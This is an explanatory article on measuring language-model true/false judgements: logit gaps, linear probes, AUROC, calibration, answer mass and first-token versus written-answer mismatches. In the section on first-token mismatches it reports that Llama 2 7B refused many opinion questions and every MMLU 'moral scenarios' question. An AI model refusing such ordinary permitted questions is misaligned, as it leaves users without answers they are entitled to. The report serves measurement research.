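# Logit gaps and linear probes for true/false questions in language models: computing, calibrating and interpreting them

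## Background: how a true/false question becomes a number

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. When the text is a true/false question, the probabilities of "True" and "False" show how strongly the model favours one answer over the other. Researchers can also ignore the answer and train a small classifier to separate true statements from false ones using the network's internal activations. Both methods produce a number, which researchers use to study which facts a model encodes and to flag answers that are likely to be wrong. The meaning of each number depends on how it is computed, so it helps to follow one prompt through the network.

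### From a prompt to a list of scores

The prompt is "Is this statement true or false? Agadir is in Morocco. Answer:". A program first splits this text into tokens, the units the model processes. Most common words are a single token, usually including the space before the word, while a rarer name such as "Agadir" may be split into two or three. The full set of tokens, called the vocabulary, has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries in current models.

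Each token then gets a vector, which is a list of numbers. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from 2024 used in many experiments on this subject, each vector has 4,096 numbers and the network has 32 layers. Each layer computes an update for each vector and adds it to that vector. The update at a given position depends only on that position and earlier ones. The vector at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state.

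Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, read the vector at the last token because only that position can have gathered information from the whole text. In the Agadir prompt, the last token is the colon. Its vector at first encodes little more than the presence of a colon, but by the last layer it must contain whatever information the model uses to pick the next token.

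The final step converts that vector into scores called logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, including "True", "False" and "Yes". The model has a vector for each token, and together these vectors form the unembedding matrix. To get a token's logit, the model multiplies the final hidden state by that token's vector, number by number, and adds up the products (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). Many models first rescale the hidden state, a step called layer normalisation.

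Logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns them into probabilities. Writing z(t) for the logit of token t:

p(t) = exp(z(t)) / (sum of exp(z(v)) over every token v in the vocabulary)

The exponential makes every value positive, and dividing by the total makes the values add up to 1. Adding 10 to every logit would not change the probabilities, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. The probabilities therefore depend only on differences between logits, and a single logit is uninformative by itself.

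Suppose "True" has a logit of 21 and "False" a logit of 19, and the softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665 and 0.090. The remaining 0.245 is spread over other tokens that could have begun the reply, such as "Yes" or "The". This example assumes the model answers immediately. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps first, so the hidden state just before its answer also reflects that text.

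The logit lens applies the model's final step to an earlier layer. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes the result as the model's prediction assuming the later layers add nothing more. This shows roughly how an answer develops across layers. It is only approximate because the unembedding matrix fits the last layer's hidden states. A later variant, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each intermediate layer, which produces better-calibrated predictions.

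### Odds, log-odds and the sigmoid

Odds are the ratio between the probabilities of two outcomes. For "True" against "False" they are 0.665 to 0.090, or about 7.4 to 1. The natural logarithm of the odds, the log-odds, is 2, which is exactly the difference between the two logits, 21 − 19. This always holds. Both probabilities have the same denominator in the softmax, so it drops out when one divides the first by the second:

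p(True) / p(False) = exp(z(True)) / exp(z(False)) = exp(z(True) − z(False))

The difference z(True) − z(False) is the logit gap, g. It is positive when the model gives "True" a higher probability than "False", negative when it gives "False" the higher probability, and zero when the two are equal.

The sigmoid function, σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)), converts log-odds back into a probability. Applied to the logit gap, it gives P(True), the probability of "True" after the probabilities of the two answers are rescaled to sum to 1. For the Agadir example, P(True) is σ(2) = 0.88, the same as 0.665 / (0.665 + 0.090).

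| Log-odds | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.7 to 1 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 148 to 1 | 0.993 |

Negative values mirror these, so log-odds of −2 give 0.12. The same change in log-odds changes the probability less near 0 or 1. Going from log-odds of 0 to 1 adds 23 percentage points, whereas going from 2 to 5 adds only 11, even though it multiplies the odds by 20. One group of items can therefore have a higher average logit gap than another but a lower average probability.

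### Two ways of taking the measurement

Reading the answer tokens is the more direct method. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) showed a model a question and a proposed answer, offered it the options "(A) True" and "(B) False", and read off the probability of each option. They named the probability of "True" P(True). Their models are now obsolete, but the procedure remains standard, though the tokens counted as the answer vary. It requires access to token probabilities, which many commercial services withhold.

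The second method needs the hidden states themselves, and so in practice a model whose weights are available. It also needs labelled statements. The label, y, is the correct answer to an item: 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The researcher runs each statement through the model, stores the hidden state h at a chosen token and layer, and fits a linear probe, which computes

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

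with one weight for each number in the hidden state and a constant b (which some designs leave out). Training adjusts the weights until true statements tend to score high and false ones low. The test is then whether this also holds for statements that played no part in the training. Poulis and colleagues, for instance, took 1,594 sentences of the type "The city of Paris is in France", trained on 1,116 of them and kept 478 for testing.

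The logit gap and a linear probe are both weighted sums of a hidden state's entries. Each logit is a weighted sum of the final hidden state, so the gap is too, with weights equal to the difference between the output vectors for "True" and "False". The model's training sets these weights, whereas a probe's weights are fitted to examples labelled by a researcher. A probe can also be fitted to any layer, so it may pick up information that the model's answer does not use.

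*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a weighted sum can be enough to separate true statements from false ones, based on a one-layer toy model. In the model's training data, true statements tended to appear alongside other true statements, and false alongside false, so telling the two apart helped to predict the text that followed. The model first memorised individual facts and only later came to separate true from false linearly. Experiments on pretrained models fit this account, though linear separation may also arise in other ways.

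In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) applied both methods to the same statements. For the answer tokens, they gave the model six worked examples, asked whether a statement was "(A) correct" or "(B) incorrect", and divided the probability of A by the combined probability of A and B. For the probe, they trained a linear classifier on the hidden state at the statement's final token. Both methods separated true from false almost perfectly when tested with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on simple statements about topics such as cities and animals, with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

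Such a figure needs careful interpretation because labels record what is true in the world, and a model may have no information about it. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of the statement that Bissau is in Congo. The statement is false, so its label is 0. But if the city never appeared in the training data, the model has no basis for treating the statement as either true or false, and a two-way probe will still classify it as one or the other.

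### AUROC, worked by hand

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly drawn true item scores higher than a randomly drawn false one. Suppose six statements have the following logit gaps, which are again invented. The three true statements place Agadir in Morocco (2.0), Riga in Latvia (1.2) and Dortmund in Germany (−0.4). The three false ones place Riga in Estonia (0.5), Bissau in Congo (−1.0) and Paris in Australia (−2.5). Each true item is paired once with each false item, and a 1 marks the pairs in which the true item has the higher gap.

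| | Riga in Estonia (0.5) | Bissau in Congo (−1.0) | Paris in Australia (−2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agadir in Morocco (2.0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Riga in Latvia (1.2) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dortmund in Germany (−0.4) | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The true item scores higher in 8 of the 9 pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. (A tie would count as half a pair.) Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect ranking gives 1. Values below 0.5 mean that the ranking runs backwards. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on plain statements about cities and tested them on versions containing "not", the AUROC at layers 4 to 10 fell close to 0. The probes still separated the two groups, but they scored the false statements higher than the true ones.

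AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 3 to all six gaps would make them all positive, so the model would answer "True" every time and its accuracy would fall from four out of six to three, but the AUROC would stay at 0.89. AUROC therefore shows whether a score contains usable information about truth, but not how accurate the model's answers are.

For the same reason, it does not measure calibration. Probabilities are calibrated if about 70% of the items assigned a probability of 0.7 are true, and likewise at every other level. Researchers measure miscalibration in several ways. Passing a probe's score through the sigmoid produces a number that looks like a probability, but does not guarantee that it is calibrated. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that a probe output of 0.5 might mean that the model is uncertain or simply that the probe cannot separate the two classes.

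### Three quantities called confidence

Papers on this subject use "confidence" for at least three different quantities, and mixing them up leads to wrong comparisons.

The first is the preference for "True", measured by the logit gap or P(True). It ranges from a firm "False" to a firm "True", so a low value indicates a preference for "False", not hesitation. For example, the claim that Paris is in Australia has a logit gap of −2.5 and a P(True) of about 0.08.

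How strongly the model prefers the answer it gives is a different quantity, which ignores the sign of the gap and runs from 0.5 to 1. For the same claim, where the model favours "False", it is 0.92. It is also tested differently, by checking whether it is higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. Of the six statements above, the model gets Dortmund in Germany and Riga in Estonia wrong, with absolute gaps of only 0.4 and 0.5, while the four correct answers all have absolute gaps of 1.0 or more. The AUROC for separating correct from wrong answers is therefore 1.0, compared with 0.89 when the signed gaps are used to rank the same statements by truth. An AUROC for "confidence" is hard to interpret without knowing which of these quantities the researchers computed.

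Either figure also depends on the prompt. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, held each model's short answers fixed and changed only the text before them. The average probability of the answer tokens was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. The ranking of the answers by probability also changed, and its AUROC for correctness rose from 0.568 to 0.757.

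The third quantity is a percentage that the model writes out on request, such as "Confidence: 80%". This number also comes from a softmax. *ConfTuner* (2025) describes how the model computes logits over number tokens and emits one of them, in this case "80". The probability of the token "80" need not be related to 80%, and neither figure has to match the probability of the answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports tests in which written confidence averaged 25 to 60 percentage points above token-probability confidence on the same items.

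Written percentages work with any model that returns text, but they appear to be a weaker guide to correctness than token probabilities. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had four models answer multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The probabilities of the option letters separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.80, against 0.51 to 0.68 for written numbers. Written confidence was better at predicting whether the model would later keep or withdraw its answer. On one benchmark, Gemma 4 31B wrote "100" for more than 98% of the items, so its scores varied too little to rank its answers.

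A model's written confidence nevertheless reflects more than its token probabilities. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) altered the hidden states of Gemma 3 27B at chosen positions and measured how its stated confidence changed. Changes at the line break just after the answer had the largest effect at layers 21 to 25, while changes at the colon just before the stated confidence had the largest effect at layers 30 to 35. This order suggests that the model assesses its answer as soon as the answer is complete and retrieves that assessment when it states its confidence. The hidden states at these positions also explained variation in written confidence that the token probabilities did not.

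## Computing the logit gap between "True" and "False"

For the Agadir prompt, the gap was the difference between two logits, 21 for "True" and 19 for "False". Measuring the gap in practice involves more decisions, because the vocabulary contains several spellings of "True", the prompt may ask for a letter instead of a word, and a chat model may not begin its reply with an answer. Researchers who make different decisions can report different gaps for the same model and statement, sometimes with opposite signs.

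### The gap as a weighted sum with fixed weights

The logit gap, g = z(True) − z(False), is the log-odds between the two answers, so the sigmoid turns it into P(True):

σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)) = 1 / (1 + p(False) / p(True)) = p(True) / (p(True) + p(False))

Write h for the final hidden state after the last normalisation, and u(t) for the vector of token t in the unembedding matrix. Each logit is the sum of their entry-by-entry products, known as the dot product, so the gap is

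g = u(True) · h − u(False) · h = (u(True) − u(False)) · h

If h had three entries instead of 4,096, it might be (2, −1, 3), with u(True) = (4, −1, 4) and u(False) = (2, 0, 5). The logits are then 21 for "True" and 19 for "False", so the gap is 2. The dot product of h with the difference between the two token vectors, (2, −1, −1), gives the same result, 4 + 1 − 3 = 2.

This difference vector is the readout direction, which acts as a linear probe with fixed weights. Most current open models add no constant at this step, so the preferred answer flips at exactly g = 0. Anything that u(True) and u(False) have in common cancels, so if part of the hidden state raises the score of every short answer word equally, the gap stays the same. The gap therefore cannot show whether the model is about to answer at all.

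The formula is exact only for the normalised hidden state. A common form of normalisation divides the hidden state by its overall size and rescales each entry by a learned constant. Because the divisor varies between prompts, the gap is not strictly linear in the state before normalisation. The divisor is always positive, so it cannot change the sign of the gap.

Some models also cap their logits. Google's Gemma 2 models, from 2024, replace each logit z with 30 × tanh(z/30), which keeps it between −30 and 30. Logits of 21 and 19 become 18.1 and 16.8, and the gap shrinks from 2 to 1.3. The capped gap is still the model's log-odds of "True" against "False", because the softmax uses the capped values, but it is no longer a weighted sum of the entries of h. The gap can also be nonlinear in h when several tokens count as "True".

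### Which tokens count as an answer

A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, usually has separate entries for "True", "true", and each of these with a space in front. Each entry has its own logit. *Mind the Gap* (2025) gives the example of the letter D, which in Llama 3.1 is token 35 on its own and token 423 with a space in front.

Whether the model usually continues with " True" or "True" depends on how the prompt ends. The token with the leading space usually follows "Answer:", while the token without it usually follows a prompt that already ends in a space. *Mind the Gap* compared these two arrangements in 15 models, using multiple-choice questions with lettered options. On MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, every model was more accurate when the space was part of the answer token, although the difference was not significant for two of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.5%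 to 63.9%, and Qwen 2.5 72B replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct at the top of the ranking. Expected calibration error, the average distance between stated probability and observed frequency, fell for 12 of the 15 models.

In *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, Phalod (2026) ended a true/false prompt with a space to make the next token more predictable. The trailing space may matter less in this case because Phalod also counted the spellings of "True" and "False" that begin with a space.

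Counting several spellings of each answer is now common. In *Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) accepted "True" and "true", each with and without a leading space, and did the same for "False". They checked that the capitalised English words were single tokens in all ten of their tokenizers. In nine of the ten, scoring only the first token of the French answer words would mean scoring a single letter, so they kept the English words even when the instructions were in another language.

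The program should look up each spelling as a continuation of the actual prompt. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Scoring the Wrong Question* that looking up a spelling in isolation can return a marker shared by all the options, which makes their scores identical. If two spellings lead to the same token, the program should count that token only once.

### Three ways of pooling the spellings

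Once several tokens count as "True", their logits have to become one number. Researchers use three rules:

- Log-sum-exp: take the exponential of each logit, add them up and take the logarithm of the total.
- Maximum: keep the highest logit and ignore the rest.
- Mean: average the logits.

The choice can decide the answer, as these invented logits show.

| Spelling | "True" side | "False" side |
|---|---|---|
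| Capital, with space | 19.5 | 19.0 |
| Capital, no space | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Lower case, with space | 13.0 | 18.0 |
| Lower case, no space | 9.5 | 17.5 |

| Rule | Pooled "True" | Pooled "False" | Gap | σ(gap) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 19.50 | 19.00 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| Log-sum-exp | 19.51 | 19.79 | −0.28 | 0.43 |
| Mean | 14.00 | 18.25 | −4.25 | 0.01 |

The most likely spelling is a form of "True", so the maximum rule favours "True". The four forms of "False" are more likely in total than the forms of "True", so log-sum-exp favours "False". The mean favours "False" far more strongly, because three of the "True" spellings have low logits.

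Of the three, only log-sum-exp, which Phalod used, compares the total probability of each answer. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, a study of moral judgements, Shi (2026) summed the probabilities of "Acceptable", "acceptable", "Yes" and "yes", did the same for their opposites, and took the difference between the logarithms of the two sums. This gives the same number as log-sum-exp because the softmax denominator cancels again.

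Yeom and colleagues used the maximum rule:

P(True) = σ(highest "True" logit − highest "False" logit)

The gap computed from the maximum logit on each side is usually close to the gap computed with log-sum-exp. With four spellings on each side, log-sum-exp exceeds the maximum by at most log 4, or 1.39, so the two gaps differ by at most that much. The difference matters mainly for items whose gap is near zero.

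The mean has no such limit because it gives every spelling equal weight, even one the model would almost never write. Adding an obscure variant to the list can therefore change the result considerably. But the mean keeps the gap linear, because averaging logits is equivalent to averaging the token vectors. This suits work on a model's internal components. For example, *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) used mean pooling to trace how individual neurons affect true/false answers. Log-sum-exp is better for estimating how likely each answer is.

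### Words, letters and the chat template

The answer options in a prompt can be the words "True" and "False" or letters that stand for them. Kadavath and colleagues offered "(A) True" and "(B) False", so the letters were the tokens to read. Yeom and colleagues asked "Is the proposed answer correct?" and requested only "True" or "False". Either design can work if the program reads the tokens that the model was told to answer with.

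One drawback of letters is that "A" is also an English word. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", which a program reading the first token would record as A. Option order also matters for both letters and words, because models can favour one position or answer word regardless of content.

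The surrounding instructions can matter just as much. Yeom and colleagues held a model's answers fixed and translated only the request to judge them. In an extreme case, one correct French answer received a P(True) of 1.00 when the request was in English or French, and below 0.001 when it was in Chinese or Hindi. On average over many settings, the language of the request changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 and the expected calibration error by at most 0.04.

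Chat models add another decision. Developers train them on conversations with special markers at the start and end of each turn, and a chat template inserts these markers into the prompt. The program then reads the first token of the model's reply. Some templates also control whether the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

Yeom and colleagues tested this setting on Qwen3-8B. They read the scores for "True" and "False" at the start of the reply, without letting the model generate any reasoning, and changed only the template. With thinking off, the median P(True) was 1.000 and the AUROC for separating correct from incorrect answers was 0.862. With thinking on, the median was 0.516 and the AUROC fell to 0.572, close to chance. A model in thinking mode normally starts its reply with a marker that opens the reasoning, so the scores at that position have little to do with its eventual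 answer.

Expected calibration error nevertheless improved from 0.236 to 0.143, so the faulty reading would have looked better on that measure alone. The error fell because about half of the answers were correct, and probabilities close to 0.5 matched that frequency even though they barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

### Answer mass

If a model gives "True" a probability of 0.9702 and "False" 0.0098, the odds are 99 to 1, the gap is 4.6 and P(True) is 0.99. If it instead gives "True" 0.0099, "False" 0.0001 and "The" the remaining 0.99, the gap and P(True) are the same. But the model will almost certainly begin with "The", and the gap compares two answers that together have only 1% of the probability.

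These two cases differ in answer mass, the share of the full next-token probability that falls on the accepted answer tokens. It is 0.98 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. If several spellings of "True" and "False" are accepted, answer mass is the sum of all their probabilities. Computing it requires the scores of the whole vocabulary. Commercial services rarely return these, so even the logit gap may have to be recovered indirectly when using them.

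Low answer mass occurs in widely used software. Guo and colleagues tested the default P(True) prompt in lm-polygraph, an open library of methods for estimating a model's confidence. The prompt quotes a question and the model's answer and offers "(A) True" and "(B) False". The library then measures the probability of the word "True". They ran it on three Qwen3 models with thinking off, using 500 questions from MMLU and 500 from TriviaQA, which has trivia questions with short written answers. On MMLU, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 0.00000000012.

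The MMLU questions contained their own instruction to answer with a letter, and the models tended to follow it. For the three models, the most likely next token was a letter from A to D on 387, 496 and 500 of the 500 items. Many of these letters were C or D, which were not options in the true/false question. When the researchers deleted this instruction, the counts fell to 0, 0 and 3. On TriviaQA, the most likely token was usually one of the prompt's own labels, "(A" or "(B", which the library does not read.

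The library's raw probability of "True" ranked correct answers no better than guessing on MMLU and worse than guessing on TriviaQA, but comparing "True" with "False" at the same position gave AUROCs of 0.660 and 0.860, respectively. The raw probability equals P(True) multiplied by the answer mass. The answer mass can dominate the ranking when it varies by orders of magnitude between items, but it cancels out in the logit gap. Here the gap was informative even though the model was extremely unlikely to write either word.

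That does not always happen. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues asked models to forecast how many of 100 readers would answer a quoted question correctly, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The models again started by answering the quoted question. Rescaling the probabilities of the five numbers to sum to 1 gave an average AUROC of 0.493 for the Qwen3 models, indistinguishable from guessing. When answer mass is low, the score may therefore be meaningless, and checking it requires labelled items.

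One fix is to write the start of the model's reply, which is called prefilling. In the forecasting experiment, the researchers began the reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" and read the next token. The median answer mass rose from below one half to above it in all nine models tested, and the AUROC for the Qwen3 models rose to 0.615.

Prefilling can also fail. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study in which models chose a number freely, reports that Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned valid numbers a total probability below 0.0001 even with a prefilled reply. In other models and settings, the total was close to 1. Researchers should therefore report answer mass for the exact prompt used, including after a repair.

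### Logits or probabilities

Studies of how a model arrives at its answer usually report the gap in logits rather than probabilities. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why, as part of a guide to experiments that replace some of a model's activations and measure the change in its output. Apart from the effect of normalisation, the logit gap is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so researchers can add up the contributions that different parts of the network make to it. The effect of the same contribution on a probability depends on the starting probability, so raising a logit by 2 can add 1 percentage point or 40.

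For example, Ahmad and colleagues took pairs of statements that differed only in whether they were true, and replaced the activations of two neurons in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with their values from the other statement in the pair. The average gap in favour of the correct answer fell from 9.4 to 4.2. The two neurons therefore account for more than half of the gap, but they would seem to matter very little on the probability scale, where the two gaps correspond to about 0.9999 and 0.986.

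The same compression occurs near zero. In Shi's study of moral judgements, the probability of "Acceptable" was below 0.1 on 59% of the items. An intervention that adds 2 to the log-odds raises a probability of 0.01 to only about 0.07.

The gap can also mislead. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that it grows whether the correct answer becomes more likely or the incorrect one becomes less likely. An intervention that broadly damages the model can weaken a strong preference for the wrong answer, and the change in the gap then looks like an improvement. They advise checking each answer's score separately.

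Probabilities are better than the logit gap for describing what the model will do. A gap that grows from 6 to 9 raises P(True) from 0.9975 to 0.9999, which hardly ever changes the answer. Researchers also compare probabilities with observed frequencies when they check calibration. Reporting P(True) and the answer mass next to the gap is useful because a reader can recover the probabilities of both answers from these two values.

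### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Even a logit gap computed from the right tokens may not match the answer the model goes on to write. Two studies measured how often this happens in multiple-choice tests. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the option chosen in the model's full reply, which they identified with a trained classifier. Their prompt for MMLU asked for a single letter. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, made the same comparison for another model, Gemma 7B (last row below).

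| Chat model | Mismatch on MMLU | Accuracy, first token | Accuracy, written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 15.1% | 51.2% | 52.0% |
| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |

The written answers were more accurate in every row, and the difference was largest for the models whose first token most often disagreed with their text. The later study gives 43.1% for the written answers of Llama 2 7B, slightly higher than the earlier study's figure. On opinion questions, the mismatch for Llama 2 7B reached 66.2%, partly because the model often refused to answer. It also refused every question in the MMLU subject "moral scenarios". A first-token reading still assigns an answer to each refused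 question, so it can also make a model look more capable than it is in use.

Other mismatches arose because the models' replies didn't start with the answer. Llama 2 models began with a space, and Gemma usually repeated "Answer:" first. Wang, Hu and colleagues tried reading the second token for Llama 2 and the third for Gemma. This made the choices slightly more stable when the wording changed, but still less stable than the written answers. Adding a sample question to the prompt could increase the mismatch. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the first-token reading for Llama 2 70B selected C about 85% of the time on opinion questions, while its written answers were spread more evenly.

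These models are now obsolete, and the tests used four or more options, but Guo and colleagues found the same problem in the newer Qwen3 models. In their forecasting experiment, the models answered the quoted question first on 62 or 63 of 64 items, then nearly always gave the requested forecast, so reading only the first token would miss the forecast.

A chat model's high confidence in its first token can reflect a fixed way of starting a reply. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that, on a set of school mathematics problems, the chat version of Gemma 4 31B gave its preferred first token an average probability of 0.995. When the researchers forced it to start with less likely tokens, the share of correct solutions stayed nearly flat. In the version without chat training, that share fell from 70% with the most likely first token to 55% with the twentieth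 most likely.

For models that reason before answering, the natural place to read the gap is the first token of the final answer. By then the reasoning text has often already determined the answer. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that five reasoning models produced 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer. Token probabilities also rise in the final answer. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports that its measure of token confidence was 3% to 20% higher there than in the reasoning.

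Tokenisation details may matter less when the model reasons step by step before answering. In *Mind the Gap*, the position of the space no longer had a significant effect on Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy with such reasoning, though it still affected calibration.

A gap measured after the model reasons reflects its preference given that particular reasoning text, and another attempt may reach the opposite conclusion. Suppose seven of ten attempts end with a gap of 8 and three with a gap of −8. The model looks almost certain in each attempt, with a P(True) of 0.9997 or 0.0003. Averaging the ten probabilities gives 0.70, which estimates how often the model answers "True". Averaging the gaps first gives 3.2, which converts to a probability of 0.96 and overstates that frequency.

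Reading a reasoning model's logits before it has reasoned avoids the need for repeated attempts, but the result may be of little use. Phalod had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which was trained on a reasoning model's output, judge its own answers to questions based on common misconceptions without reasoning first. Its P(True) separated correct from incorrect answers with an AUROC of 0.494, against 0.667 for Qwen2.5-7B, a chat model of similar size. The missing reasoning may explain the poor result, but the two models also differ in other ways, and Phalod did not test the DeepSeek model's judgements after it had reasoned.

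## Comparing the gap on true items and on false items

A logit gap of 5.5 converts to a P(True) of 0.996. Whether a statement with that gap is likely to be true depends on the gaps the same model produces for false statements. The gap is strong evidence of truth if false statements usually have gaps around −5, but weak evidence if they usually have gaps around 5. Researchers therefore run labelled statements through the model and compare the gaps for true and false statements.

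### Separation, offset and spread

Write μ1 for the mean gap on true items and μ0 for the mean gap on false items. Their difference, μ1 − μ0, is the separation. The midpoint between them is m = (μ1 + μ0)/2, and the offset is its distance from zero, the point at which the model's answer flips. The gaps also vary within each class. Their standard deviation is the spread, σ, which for now is the same in both classes. Dividing the separation by the spread gives the sensitivity:

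d′ = (μ1 − μ0) / σ

In an invented model, the gaps follow a normal distribution in each class, with μ1 = 6, μ0 = 4 and σ = 1, and half the test items are true. The separation is 2, the midpoint is 5 and d′ is 2. Zero lies four standard deviations below the mean for false items, so the model answers "True" to almost every item and its accuracy is 50%.

Its gaps still separate true items from false ones well. If the gaps on true and false items are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution function, or about 0.92 here. Moving the threshold from 0 to 5 would raise accuracy to Φ(d′/2), or 84%, the highest any threshold can achieve on this set.

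Adding a constant to every gap changes the offset but not the separation or d′. Multiplying every gap by a positive constant changes the separation and the spread in proportion, so d′ stays the same. The separations of two models therefore can't be compared without their spreads. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92 if the spread is 1, but only 0.64 if the spread is 4.

### Signed gaps, absolute gaps and gaps towards the correct answer

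The formulas above use the signed gap, g. Its absolute value, |g|, averages 5 in the running example, even though half of the answers are wrong.

Some studies instead average the gap towards the correct answer, (2y − 1)g. This equals g for true items and −g for false ones, so it is positive whenever the model is right. If a share π of the items is true, its average is

πμ1 − (1 − π)μ0 = (μ1 − μ0)/2 + (2π − 1)m

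On a balanced set the last term is zero, so the average is half the separation. On any other set, the offset also contributes. The model in the running example averages 1 on a balanced set, 5 on a set with 90% true items and −3 on a set with 10% true items. These differences come only from the share of true items, although an average of 5 would suggest a model that strongly favours correct answers and −3 one that is systematically wrong. Even a model that gives every statement a gap of 5 would average 4 on the set with 90% true items. Reporting μ1 and μ0 separately avoids this problem.

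### When the raw gap equals the correct log-odds

The class means and the spread also determine how likely an item with a given gap is to be true. Let f1(g) and f0(g) be the densities of the gap among true and false items, and let logit(π) stand for log(π/(1 − π)), the log-odds of drawing a true item. Bayes' rule gives

log-odds of "true" given g = logit(π) + log f1(g) − log f0(g)

For two normal distributions with the same spread, the constants in front of the exponentials cancel, which leaves

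log f1(g) − log f0(g) = [(g − μ0)² − (g − μ1)²] / (2σ²)

Expanding the squares removes the g² terms, and the remainder simplifies to ((μ1 − μ0)/σ²)(g − m). The correct log-odds are therefore

logit(π) + ((μ1 − μ0)/σ²)(g − m)

This is a straight line in g. The raw gap is calibrated only if the line is g itself, with slope 1 and intercept 0. The slope is 1 if μ1 − μ0 = σ², and the intercept is then 0 if m = logit(π).

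The running example fails both conditions. Its separation is 2 and its variance is 1, so the correct log-odds are 2(g − 5).

| Gap | Raw P(True) | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 0.982 | 0.12 |
| 5.0 | 0.993 | 0.50 |
| 5.5 | 0.996 | 0.73 |
| 6.0 | 0.998 | 0.88 |

The offset makes the raw probabilities much too high. Removing it is not enough, because the gaps also differ too little between statements. For example, subtracting the offset of 5 from a gap of 5.5 gives a probability of 0.62, but the correct probability is 0.73.

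The midpoint condition depends on the share of true items in the test set. If 80% of the items were true, logit(π) would be 1.39, and a gap of 5.5 in the running example would mean a probability of 0.92 instead of 0.73. A perfectly calibrated gap would have its midpoint at 1.39 on that set, so an offset is not always an error. The same gap cannot be calibrated on both a balanced set and one with mostly true items.

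On a balanced set, a calibrated gap has means of σ²/2 and −σ²/2, and its d′ equals σ. Van Leeuwen and Brümmer (2013), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood-ratios in speaker recognition*, derived this for systems that decide whether two recordings come from the same speaker. They also proved that if calibrated scores are normal in one class, they are also normal in the other, with the same variance. *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex* (2025) restates this second result.

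Van Leeuwen and Brümmer then computed the slope and intercept from the class means and variance and tested the corrected scores on 25 sets of recordings. The average error was 0.375, compared with 0.376 for a correction fitted by logistic regression. The two classes of scores happened to have nearly equal variances, and they advise against this method when scores are far from normally distributed.

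The requirement that d′ equal σ allows a quick check on real gaps. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) asked six open models, before and after post-training, whether German texts were written by a human or an AI, and measured the logit gap between "AI" and "human". The spread within a class, σ, was 0.21 to 0.53 in the base models and 0.61 to 2.89 in the post-trained ones. To match this wider spread, d′ would have had to rise too, but it fell by 0.34 on average.

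### Unequal spreads

If true items have a spread of σ1 and false items a spread of σ0, the g² terms no longer cancel:

log-odds = logit(π) + log(σ0/σ1) + (g − μ0)²/(2σ0²) − (g − μ1)²/(2σ1²)

The relation between the gap and the correct log-odds is now curved. If the means stay at 6 and 4 but true items have a spread of 2, an extra unit of gap adds about 2 to the log-odds near g = 6 and about 0.5 near g = 4. At a gap of 5.5, the probability of truth falls from 0.73 to 0.60.

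Below a gap of 3.33, the curve turns upwards. A statement with a gap of 1 has a 66% chance of being true, higher than one with a gap of 5. This happens because gaps that low are very rare among false items and slightly less rare among true items, whose gaps are more widely spread. Few items fall in this region, but a straight-line correction will get them wrong.

*Calculation of forensic likelihood ratios* (2016) reports a similar reversal in simulated scores for comparing forensic samples, where the log-likelihood ratio rose with the score up to about 0.4 and then fell. Assuming equal spreads did not help, because the large pooled spread made every score appear to carry almost no evidence.

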